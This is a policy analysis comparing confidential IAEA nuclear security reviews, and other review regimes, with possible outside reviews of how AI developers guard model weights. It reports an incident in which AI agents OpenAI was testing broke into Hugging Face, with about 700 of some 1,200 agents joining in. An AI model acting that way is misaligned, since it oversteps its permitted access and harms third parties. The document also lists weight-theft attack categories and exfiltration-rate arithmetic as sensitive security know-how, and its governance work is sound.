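Suppose instead that every country publishes a summary of its report, and that the summary is favourable for 80% of the well protected countries and 30% of the poorly protected ones. Of the 110 favourable summaries, 80 are about well protected countries, so the estimate for a country with a favourable summary rises to about 73%.

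| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Favourable if well protected | Favourable if poorly protected | Estimate after a favourable result | Estimate after an unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Published summary | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |

The summary is more informative because poorly protected countries are much less likely to get a favourable summary than a favourable press release. On these figures, an outsider would need about 18 favourable press releases on the same country to learn as much as from one favourable summary, even if each mission reached its conclusions independently. An outsider would learn more from a press release if it were unfavourable, but only 15 of the 200 countries would get an unfavourable press release, compared with 90 that would get an unfavourable summary.

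The true percentages are unknown, and the gap between press releases and summaries could be smaller than this. Real reports are also not just favourable or unfavourable, and much of their value is in the detail.

### What the Netherlands published

The Dutch mission of October 2023 is a good example because outsiders can compare the public announcement with the team's summary. The team visited three sites, including a cancer hospital, and spoke to two transport companies. The IAEA (2023) announced the end of the mission in a press release. An IAEA official quoted by Nuclear Engineering International said the findings pointed to "a well-established national nuclear security regime".

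The summary's overall conclusion is equally favourable, finding the regime in line with the amended Convention and international recommendations. But the IAEA team also lists seven topics it considered important for the government to address.

One concern was the lack of armed responders at Dutch nuclear sites. Dutch law forbids private guards to use force, so they have to call the police. The team pointed out that saboteurs might need only a short time to attack a reactor, and that many countries with similar laws post police at the site. It suggested that the government evaluate whether its arrangement was reliable enough. The agreement governing the police response was also out of date, though the team found no evidence that agencies were working together badly.

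The team recommended evaluating whether the regulator had enough resources, since the Netherlands was planning more nuclear power. It called for stronger rules on computer security, because a computer failure could disable a site's physical protection. It also found that some regulations required operators to achieve a result without clearly defining how to measure it. It thought the government should set more detailed rules in other areas, such as which jobs require vetting.

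Readers would have learned from the press coverage that the Netherlands was doing well, but they would have needed the summary to know what to ask the minister about. A member of parliament could ask a year later whether the government had updated the police agreement only because people outside the government knew it was out of date.

Publication carried a risk, because a would-be saboteur can confirm from the summary that armed police have to travel to the site. But the law on private guards was already public, and someone watching the gates could probably have worked out the rest. The summary omits response times, the design basis threat and the weaknesses of particular sites. The benefit of publication seems to outweigh the risk here, provided the government acts on the advice reasonably quickly.

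### Partial remedies

Nilsson and her co-authors credited three countries, the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada, with publishing results on their national regulations. Australia has also published an edited report. The director of the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), which trains security managers, called Canada's publication "a leading example of transparency". The full reports need editing because they mix national and local matters. The Hungarian report, for example, contained security information about specific sites, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *IAEA completes nuclear security review mission in Hungary*.

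But governments normally decide whether to publish after they have seen the report. If those with good reports publish and those with bad ones don't, favourable summaries are weaker evidence that missions can tell good protection from bad, because they partly reflect who chose to publish. Not publishing would then be only a weak sign of a bad report, since most hosts don't publish regardless of what their report contains. A government could avoid this problem by promising before the team arrives that it will publish a summary. Nilsson and her co-authors propose a standard template for what hosts should release, which would also make it harder to leave out unfavourable findings.

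The IAEA's database of good practices is meant to help member states learn from one another. A site manager can find useful ideas there, such as promptly disabling the passes of staff who are on sick leave or a long business trip. But the database contains only successes, and the public examples do not name the host, so an outsider cannot use them to judge any particular country.

The IAEA could do the same for common weaknesses. Nilsson and her co-authors suggested that it search its confidential reports for findings it could share without attribution. Because only about 60 countries have hosted missions, it would have to leave out unusual details that might identify one of them. Operators would learn which mistakes to look for in their own facilities, but foreign governments would still not know which countries had made them.

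Governments can also report on their own nuclear security, as many did for the Nuclear Security Summits. These national reports can cover subjects that a two-week mission did not, such as the regulator's budget or how often guards take part in exercises. But a summary written by the mission team is better evidence of what the mission found. If a government misrepresented the findings in its own report, the IAEA would know, but it could not publish the relevant part of the mission report without that government's permission.

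### Safety reviews that are public by default

The IAEA has long published reports from a similar program, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, which sends foreign experts to examine how a country regulates nuclear and radiation safety. As with IPPAS, the host invites the team and decides what to do with its advice. IPPAS reports are confidential by default, but under the *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), the IAEA will publish the report 90 days after sending it to the host unless the host specifically asks for it to remain restricted.

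The IAEA's online calendar of missions shows the effect of confidentiality. It has download links for the safety reviews of Lithuania, Romania and Greece, but none for the IPPAS mission to Senegal. Safety reports can be published quickly. Lithuanian regulator VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026) appeared less than two months after the team left. The team made five recommendations and eight suggestions, and the regulator planned to send the government an action plan.

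The Netherlands hosted both a safety review and a security review in 2023. In June it published the full safety report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the Netherlands*, but in October it published only a summary of the security review. The same government made both decisions, so the difference probably comes from the subject rather than the government's attitude to openness. Safety reports are easier to publish because revealing a regulator's staff shortage does not make a reactor more likely to break down, whereas a saboteur might use information about the reactor's guards.

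A host that expects publication has more reason to argue for gentle wording. The IAEA safety guidelines limit this by letting the host correct facts in the preliminary report but not change the agreed recommendations. They also address the fear that newspapers will use the reports to rank countries. Like the published report on Latvia (IAEA, 2024), they warn readers not to judge a country by its number of findings.

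### How other reviewers handle access and publication

The IAEA's safety reviews differ from IPPAS in only one main feature, the default rule on publication. Other arrangements differ more, and the table compares four of them with IPPAS.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPAS missions | By invitation | A press release, and more only if the host agrees | The host decides |
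| IAEA safety reviews | By invitation, though EU countries must invite a peer review at least every ten years | Full report after 90 days, unless the host objects | The host decides, often under public scrutiny |
| Aviation audits | Member states have agreed to accept them | Safety results are public; security results are mostly restricted | Other governments may restrict the country's airlines |
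| Reviews among nuclear operators | A condition of membership | Confidential, but American chief executives see one another's grades | Pressure from other operators and, in the United States, from an insurer |
| IAEA safeguards | Required by a binding agreement | Reports to member states, some of them public | Possible referral to the UN Security Council |

### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for civil aviation and audits how well governments enforce them. The audits began in 1996 as voluntary assessments with confidential reports, much like IPPAS. ICAO's member states decided this was not enough, and in 1999 they replaced it with regular, mandatory safety audits. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that results should also become public, and set a deadline of March 2008 for states to consent, after which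 ICAO would name those that had not.

ICAO cannot fine a country or close its airports, but other governments can keep out that country's airlines. In early 2015 an ICAO audit found serious problems in how Thailand certified airlines. Ignoring the findings would have hurt Thailand's airlines, which needed permission to land abroad. Japan and South Korea blocked some new flights by Thai carriers that spring. ICAO gave Thailand a public "red flag" in June, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating in December. Thailand then put its airlines through a new certification process, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017.

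ICAO audits security separately from safety, under a programme that began in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The security audits are also mandatory, but the detailed reports are confidential. Other member states see only limited information about the results, though this is more than IPPAS gives them. So even an organisation that publishes its safety audits, and whose members cannot simply decline a review, has decided that the public should not read about gaps in airport security.

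### Reviews among nuclear operators

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) followed in 1989, after Chernobyl. Both send experienced staff from other plants to review how a member runs its plant. They deal mainly with safety and reliability rather than theft or sabotage, and they keep their reports confidential.

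INPO withholds its reports from the public, but not from everyone with influence over a plant. It grades each plant, and chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff can read the reports. American operators also have a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants, because the law makes all of them contribute if a major accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will cover.

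This pressure does not always work quickly, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, private criticism was more effective after the regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant in private for years when the commission found that operators had been asleep in the control room and, in March 1987, ordered it to shut down. INPO then sent the company's board a severe criticism of its management, and the two top executives soon left.

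American plants did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and competition in electricity markets later made shutdowns more expensive.

### Compulsory inspections in Iran

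Safeguards inspectors have the strongest legal right of access of any reviewers in the table, but a government or a war can still keep them out, as happened in Iran. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later allowed visits to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. A new war began in February 2026, and the agency stopped all its verification work in the country, according to a statement by its head, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant around the start of June.

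By then the agency had been unable to check about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for almost a year. Inspectors had also never seen Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the attacks began the next day, when the first inspection was due. The IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location 17 months later.

On 9 September 2026, the Board of Governors voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any measure in the Council. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", while its president offered inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

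Neither the referral nor public criticism had reopened the bombed sites to inspectors by late November. That month, the agency reported that it could not conclude that all of Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

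Still, because Iran had a duty to admit inspectors, their absence was informative to other governments. Those governments knew which sites the IAEA had not visited, how much uranium it could not account for, and since when. The agency's failure to verify the uranium does not prove that Iran diverted any, but other governments could see that there was a problem. By contrast, they can conclude very little when a country does not host an IPPAS mission, because countries have no duty to host one.

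Safeguards are not fully transparent either. The November report was confidential, although journalists described its contents on the day it was issued. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, criticised the IAEA's annual safeguards report for no longer showing whether inspectors had met their minimum goals for how much they check and how soon (FDD, 2017). Readers therefore could not easily tell how well the inspections supported the IAEA's conclusions.

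### Does openness or compulsion explain better results?

Making reviews compulsory seems to make them more regular. ICAO could audit countries that would never have volunteered, and EU law sets a maximum interval between peer reviews of nuclear safety regulation. IPPAS missions depend on each government's interest at the time.

It is harder to say what makes countries or operators improve after a review. INPO's record suggests that publishing the results is not essential, since American plants improved while the reports stayed confidential. But the people who saw the results could penalize plants that did badly. In Thailand's case, Japan and South Korea acted before ICAO publicly flagged the country, so other governments' knowledge of the results may have mattered more than the public's. The publicity then made the problem harder for Thailand to play down.

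Compulsory access achieves little if nobody can agree on a penalty. The Security Council's members agreed on sanctions after Iran's referral in 2006 but were divided in 2026, although inspectors had a legal right of access both times.

Reviews probably lead to change when the results reach someone who can penalise inaction, such as an insurer, a regulator or a government that controls landing rights. Publication is one way to reach such people, and making reviews compulsory ensures there is a result for them to see. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few cases, most of them about safety, and all of them had other causes at work. The evidence is also biased in favour of openness, because outsiders can see improvement most easily when the results are public. For example, Canada's progress on its safety findings is public, but its progress on its security findings is not.

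IPPAS reports reach the national regulator, which has power over operators, but they rarely reach anyone with power over the regulator's own government. The Dutch example suggests that a parliament could sometimes put pressure on the government if it received an edited summary. Other governments could apply more pressure, but sharing security findings with them is riskier than sharing safety findings, because one of them might use the security findings to plan an attack.

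## What would reviewers of model weight protection examine, and who does it now?

A body that reviewed AI developers would need a benchmark, as IPPAS teams do. The nearest thing to one is RAND's 2024 scale of five levels of protection for model weights. Outsiders already review AI developers in several ways, and recent laws and pledges will add more. But most of these reviews concern how models behave, and few outsiders check whether someone could steal the weights.

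### What there is to review

Reviewers would first need to know where the weights are. RAND considers five settings: training, research on large trained models, the company's internal use, the online service customers use, and computers run by another organisation. A model can be in several of these at once, each with its own staff and machines. A forgotten copy on a badly protected server would let a thief bypass all the better defences. RAND therefore treats keeping the weights on a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls. A reviewer could ask for the company's list of copies and look for any missing from it.

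Reviewers would also examine who can access the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The number matters less if staff work through software that lets them use a model without being able to copy its weights. So a reviewer would need to know what authorised people can do as well as how many there are.

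The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Reviewers could examine how the company vets and trains staff, whether it runs an insider threat programme, and how employees report concerns. For the higher levels of protection, RAND adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors and other people with influence over the company.

Developers also depend on other firms for chips, buildings and much of their software. RAND wants companies to monitor and secure their whole supply chain, including air conditioners. A reviewer would look for an inventory of software, rules for choosing hardware, and evidence that suppliers' security matches the developer's own. At RAND's strictest level, the developer would use only hardware and software it made itself or got from an extremely reliable source, which few if any companies could do today.

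Because the weights are so large, a developer can also slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection that carries 125 megabytes a second, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. If the hardware limits the rate to 1 megabyte a second, copying takes about 23 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

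RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because a popular service needs a high output limit. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 4 megabytes of ordinary text every second, so the limit on its total output must be at least that high. A thief who managed to hide the weights in this traffic could steal them in less than six days.

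A limit on copying the weights delays a thief, but the delay helps only if someone is watching. Reviewers could check whether the company logs every interaction with the weights, who reads the logs, and whether an intruder could alter them. They could also ask who is on call when an alarm goes off, what those people may shut down, and whom the company must tell. A record with no incidents would not be very reassuring because, according to RAND, most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

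RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual forms of access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which means working through people

A thief may need only one route, so good protection in one category does not make up for poor protection in another, and averaging scores across the nine would be misleading. Computer specialists could not cover all nine. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks but differed widely on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, so a review team would also need people with experience in those areas.

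Finally, reviewers could use the results of the developer's own tests. RAND calls for outside reviews from its second level up. The third level adds an elite outside team with access to designs and code, and the fourth adds attempts to get the weights out. A team visiting for two weeks could not repeat this work, but it could read the results and check what the company had fixed.

### RAND's five levels

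RAND defined each security level (SL) by the strongest class of attacker it should stop. The table gives examples of what RAND expects at each level, on top of everything in the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access controls, multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
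| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or do not target the company specifically | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders | Software that makes copying harder, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
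| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each kind of attack was for each class of attacker, and used the ratings to decide which protections belong at which level. The experts assumed the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND then placed the defence against each attack at the level matching the weakest class of attacker for which the attack scored above 1. If an attack scored 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for the fourth, the defence against it would go into SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks were feasible only for the one or two most capable classes.

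The scores are rough averages of opinion, and RAND adjusted the levels through further discussion. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some said the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Governments would probably care most about those upper levels, where the benchmark is least settled. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

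The scores also refer to a single operation, but a leading developer may face many. If 20 independent attempts each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. A developer whose system can "likely thwart" one attack may therefore still lose its weights to repeated attacks.

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. Some countries' intelligence services also use state power against domestic organisations, and RAND expects developers in those countries to have a much harder time protecting their weights. A review team invited by such a government would be badly placed to examine this problem.

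### Standards work since 2024

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Much of the later work has tried to turn SL5 into something engineers can build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants who are developing a roadmap and standard for SL5. They include decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders.

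Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. They argue that AI data centres need their own standards, which should be easy to update and should slow developers down as little as possible. They take the term SL5 from RAND and define it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers. That is a sensible aim, but a reviewer could confirm only that a company had a plausible argument for meeting it, since nobody can arrange a full-strength test by a major intelligence service.

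Attackers' abilities may change faster than the standards. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in the United States in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo expects AI models to make less well-resourced attackers more capable. If so, criminals may soon manage some attacks that RAND's experts thought only states could carry out. The definitions of the security levels could stay the same, but companies would need stronger measures to reach each level.

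Like weights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better are worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to protecting them, identifying 44 kinds of attack and proposing five further security levels. A person could pass on some of these insights in a brief conversation. This complicates any review by outsiders, since a visiting expert could remember a useful idea seen on a screen.

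More general government standards are at an earlier stage. The *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, was still seeking comments in January on the structure of its guidance for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI. The outline assumes that an organisation already has NIST's "moderate" set of security controls, whereas RAND's SL4 includes the strictest federal standard for cloud services. All this work is American, so other governments might want a say in the text before accepting it as the benchmark for an international review.

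### Where developers say they stand

Developers publish policies that promise stronger security as their models become more capable, but the policies are hard to compare. A second RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a variety of standards, including RAND's levels, NIST's controls and general standards for commercial companies. The developers also differed in how they assessed a model's capabilities and what would trigger more protection.

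Two companies reported that they had raised their security in 2025. In May, Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could not rule out that its newest Claude model could help someone develop biological weapons. The security standard was meant to make theft harder for most attackers, but not to stop the most sophisticated state programmes. Google adopted stronger measures after it found that a version of its Gemini model was approaching the point where it could help users carry out damaging cyberattacks.

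Companies can also change the promises reviewers would hold them to. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). No leading developer appears to have publicly claimed that it has reached SL5.

These statements are the companies' own, and there are reasons for caution. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies, and think there have probably been many similar cases that the public does not know about.

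### What RAND learned from other American industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States gets private organisations to protect things whose loss would harm other people. They compared seven sets of security rules, covering nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified information and defence contractors' data. They also drew on a federal programme for cloud services. In early 2025 they interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

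They found that the rules needed four elements to work: a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and a way to enforce it. More organisations fell short where one of these was weak. They also stress that requirements should be proportionate to the risk and to what an organisation can manage, and that affected companies should have a say in them.

The findings on checking compliance are the most relevant to outside review. The US Department of Defense at first let contractors certify their own computer security. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place, and some lacked multifactor authentication. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment. Health regulators had also relied mainly on self-assessment, and they found widespread failures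 to comply when they began to audit a sample of organisations.

Independent checks have their own weaknesses. The number of health data investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while complaints rose. Some automated scanners used to check companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The government left its cybersecurity guidance for the chemical industry unchanged for more than a decade. A review body for AI would face all three problems, and outdated guidance would be the most serious because the field changes so quickly.

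The nuclear case covers national regulation, not IPPAS. American plants need a licence to operate, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke. The commission requires plants to report certain events and performance figures, sends inspectors to those with repeated or serious problems, and publishes its enforcement actions. But Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in general used penalties sparingly and usually gave organisations time to fix problems. Auditors often advised companies on how to improve, much as an IPPAS team does, though they were backed by a regulator's powers.

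The RAND team set out four ways to apply these lessons to AI developers:

- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. A new institute could inspect them, run its own penetration tests, impose fines and suspend operations.
- **Approval for federal use.** Developers that wanted to sell to federal agencies would need to pass an outside assessment.
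- **Industry certification.** A consortium of companies would set standards, send auditors to members and publish a list of those that passed.
- **Voluntary cooperation.** Companies would choose their own practices, while the government shared intelligence and gave them access to its penetration testers and staff vetting.

Mitch and colleagues expect enforced standards to give the most security, including against state attackers, but to cost industry the most. They think strict regulation could be justified if policymakers believe frontier AI could become catastrophic, and lighter arrangements if policymakers think the danger is smaller.

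These ratings are reasoned judgments, since the researchers had too little public data to establish which existing systems produced the best security. They also spoke to relatively few current AI company employees and looked mainly at American rules. Their evidence that self-certification is unreliable is fairly strong, because auditors found the failures directly. It supports using an independent reviewer, but does not show that the reviewer needs to be foreign.

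### How confident could an auditor be?

RAND's security levels describe how strong a company's protection is, but not how sure an outsider can be of that strength. Two reviewers could both report that a company had reached SL3, even if one had read its policies for a week and the other had worked inside the company for a year.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for this, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It is part of their wider plan for "frontier AI auditing", in which independent experts would use non-public information to check developers' claims and practices. The plan covers theft of weights, under information security, as well as misuse of models, unintended behaviour, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

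| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, some internal information and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; deeper access to systems, internal records and staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
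| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any concern | Extremely sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but they describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and suggest that it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

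Audits at the lower levels would reveal fairly little about a company's protection against theft. An AAL-1 audit concentrates on one AI system, and the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2, auditors could find basic failures in security controls, but they would not directly verify all the important parts of a company's information security until AAL-3. An IPPAS mission is similar to an AAL-1 audit in length and in how much reviewers trust the host, but it covers how security is organised as a whole.

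This wider view matters because an accurate audit of one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its public service well but stores its model weights insecurely. An auditor who tested only the service might approve the developer without noticing how easily a thief could take the weights.

Auditors given access could leak or lose what they see. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest having them work on company premises or monitored devices, and dividing the most sensitive material among members of the team. Researchers have also tried software that lets an evaluator and a company run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in one trial, but so far the method has been used only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

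Another difficulty is who pays. An auditor that depends on a few large clients may be reluctant to criticise them, as happened in financial auditing before the collapse of Enron. At AAL-3 and above, the plan requires someone other than the audited company to pay. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. Their optimism about timing therefore deserves some caution, but this conflict of interest hardly weakens their account of what different kinds of access can reveal.

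### Who reviews developers' security today

The table lists the main arrangements in place or promised by early October 2026, and whether they deal with the theft of weights.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can see or do | Does it cover weight theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI evaluators | Usually test models with the same access as customers | Rarely; mostly model behaviour |
| Commercial security auditors and testers | Examine a company's systems under a confidential contract | Yes, if the contract includes the systems that hold weights |
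| British and American government institutes | Test models before release, sometimes with internal documents | Mostly model behaviour |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office receives companies' safety and security plans | Yes |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The state can hold developers to disclosure and reporting duties | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Depends on what auditors must check |
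| White House accord | An external auditor, on a voluntary basis | Not explicit in its reported terms |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised places inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Unclear; probably more about model behaviour |

Brundage and colleagues surveyed private and government reviews as they stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary customer, and a select few had early or deeper access. Evaluators concentrated on what models could do or tended to do, and paid little attention to how the company was run. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

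The British and American institutes had gone somewhat further. In some tests they saw internal documents or the model's written reasoning, and they found problems that developers fixed before release. This shows that companies will share sensitive information with a government body, at least one from their own country or a close ally. But testing whether a model gives dangerous answers does not show who can copy the model.

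Commercial security firms are more likely to examine the systems that hold weights. Companies routinely let penetration testers into their networks and show confidential material to auditors. But the customer normally sets the scope, and the full results stay private. An outsider who learns that a developer passed such an audit may not know whether it covered the weights or how strong an attacker the auditor assumed.

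New laws and codes give developers clearer duties. Brundage and colleagues compared the EU Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, with the California and New York laws, and found that all three fully covered information security, including theft. Officials can hold a company to these rules, but a written plan is weaker evidence than a visit because it shows how the company intends to protect its weights and may not show whether staff follow it.

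Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for annual audits, starting in 2028. How much these audits reveal about protection against theft will depend on the standard auditors apply. If auditors check whether a company follows its own safety policy, the audits should cover weight security, because Brundage and colleagues found that the leading developers' policies all cover it. But such an audit would hold the company only to what its policy requires.

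Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord has no legal force, and Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) presents it as self-policing. The accord's reported terms include internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. An auditor of internal controls could well examine who has access to the weights, but each company may have considerable freedom to decide what the audit covers.

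Earlier that month, Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic's promise came in an essay about the pace of AI development, so the evaluators may spend most of their time on what new models can do. But evaluators who work there every day could notice lax security that a visiting team would miss, if their agreement with the company lets them look into it and report it.

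A developer can also invite outsiders to investigate a specific failure and let them publish, as OpenAI did after an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a report on the attack alongside reports from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. These investigations covered the agents' behaviour, not how OpenAI protects its weights.

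## Where does the nuclear comparison hold, and where does it fail?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" commonly object that software is harder to track than nuclear material, AI changes faster than institutions can respond, private companies dominate the field, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it is worth knowing when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

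Most of these objections concern bodies that would monitor AI development. A body modelled on IPPAS would only review how developers protect their models, so some of the objections matter less. But the reviewers' own governments may want to steal the model weights, a problem the list leaves out.

### When the thief may be a government

Nuclear security is mainly meant to stop terrorists, criminals and insiders, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) explains why. Non-state groups probably cannot build a modern nuclear weapon, but they may be able to build a crude one, and the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. All governments benefit from keeping that material away from terrorists. A government that wants a bomb is more likely to produce its own material, which is a matter for safeguards, than to steal another country's.

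The most capable thief of model weights may be a rival government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who stole them could erase years of technological advantage. The countries with the most expertise to offer a review team also have large intelligence services. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a remark by an FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. The first figure is old and the second comes from an interested party, but both countries clearly have the means to attempt such a theft.

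A host will probably show a multinational team only what it would show the member it trusts least. That might be very little if an American developer had to admit a Chinese expert, or a Chinese developer had to admit an American one. Even an honest expert could face questions from their own government on returning home. The team's list of weaknesses would also be very useful to an intelligence service planning a theft.

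RAND's examples of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security include Iran's nuclear programme and American nuclear power plants. States have still kept inviting IAEA missions, partly because they choose what to reveal.

Many of the people who might steal model weights are criminals or disgruntled employees, whom every government wants to stop. *AI Security Priorities* notes that a model's safeguards are often in the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. The United States and China would both have reason to prevent this. A review limited to protection against criminals and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, could therefore rest on a shared interest much like the one behind IPPAS.

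Rivals find it harder to discuss protection against leading states. Hatz describes Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety and security with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. For the same reason, rivals might exchange advice on vetting staff but not on designing an isolated network.

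A team drawn only from allies would avoid some of this difficulty, but it would do little to reassure the other side and could look like an attempt to keep the allies ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance.

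### Copying without loss

When someone steals plutonium, the owner has less of it. Nuclear operators and safeguards inspectors use this fact to look for missing material. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that a facility must measure all its nuclear material and send the IAEA an itemised list. The agency then checks whether the figures add up. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

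unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg. It should have 105 kg. If it measures only 103 kg, then 2 kg are unaccounted for, which is enough to count as Category I material. Measurement error might explain the gap, but someone would have to investigate.

If a developer starts the year with four copies of a model's weights, makes two more and deletes one, it should have five at the end. If a thief also made a copy during the year, the developer would still count five, and the difference between the expected and counted totals would be zero, because the developer can count only the copies it knows about.

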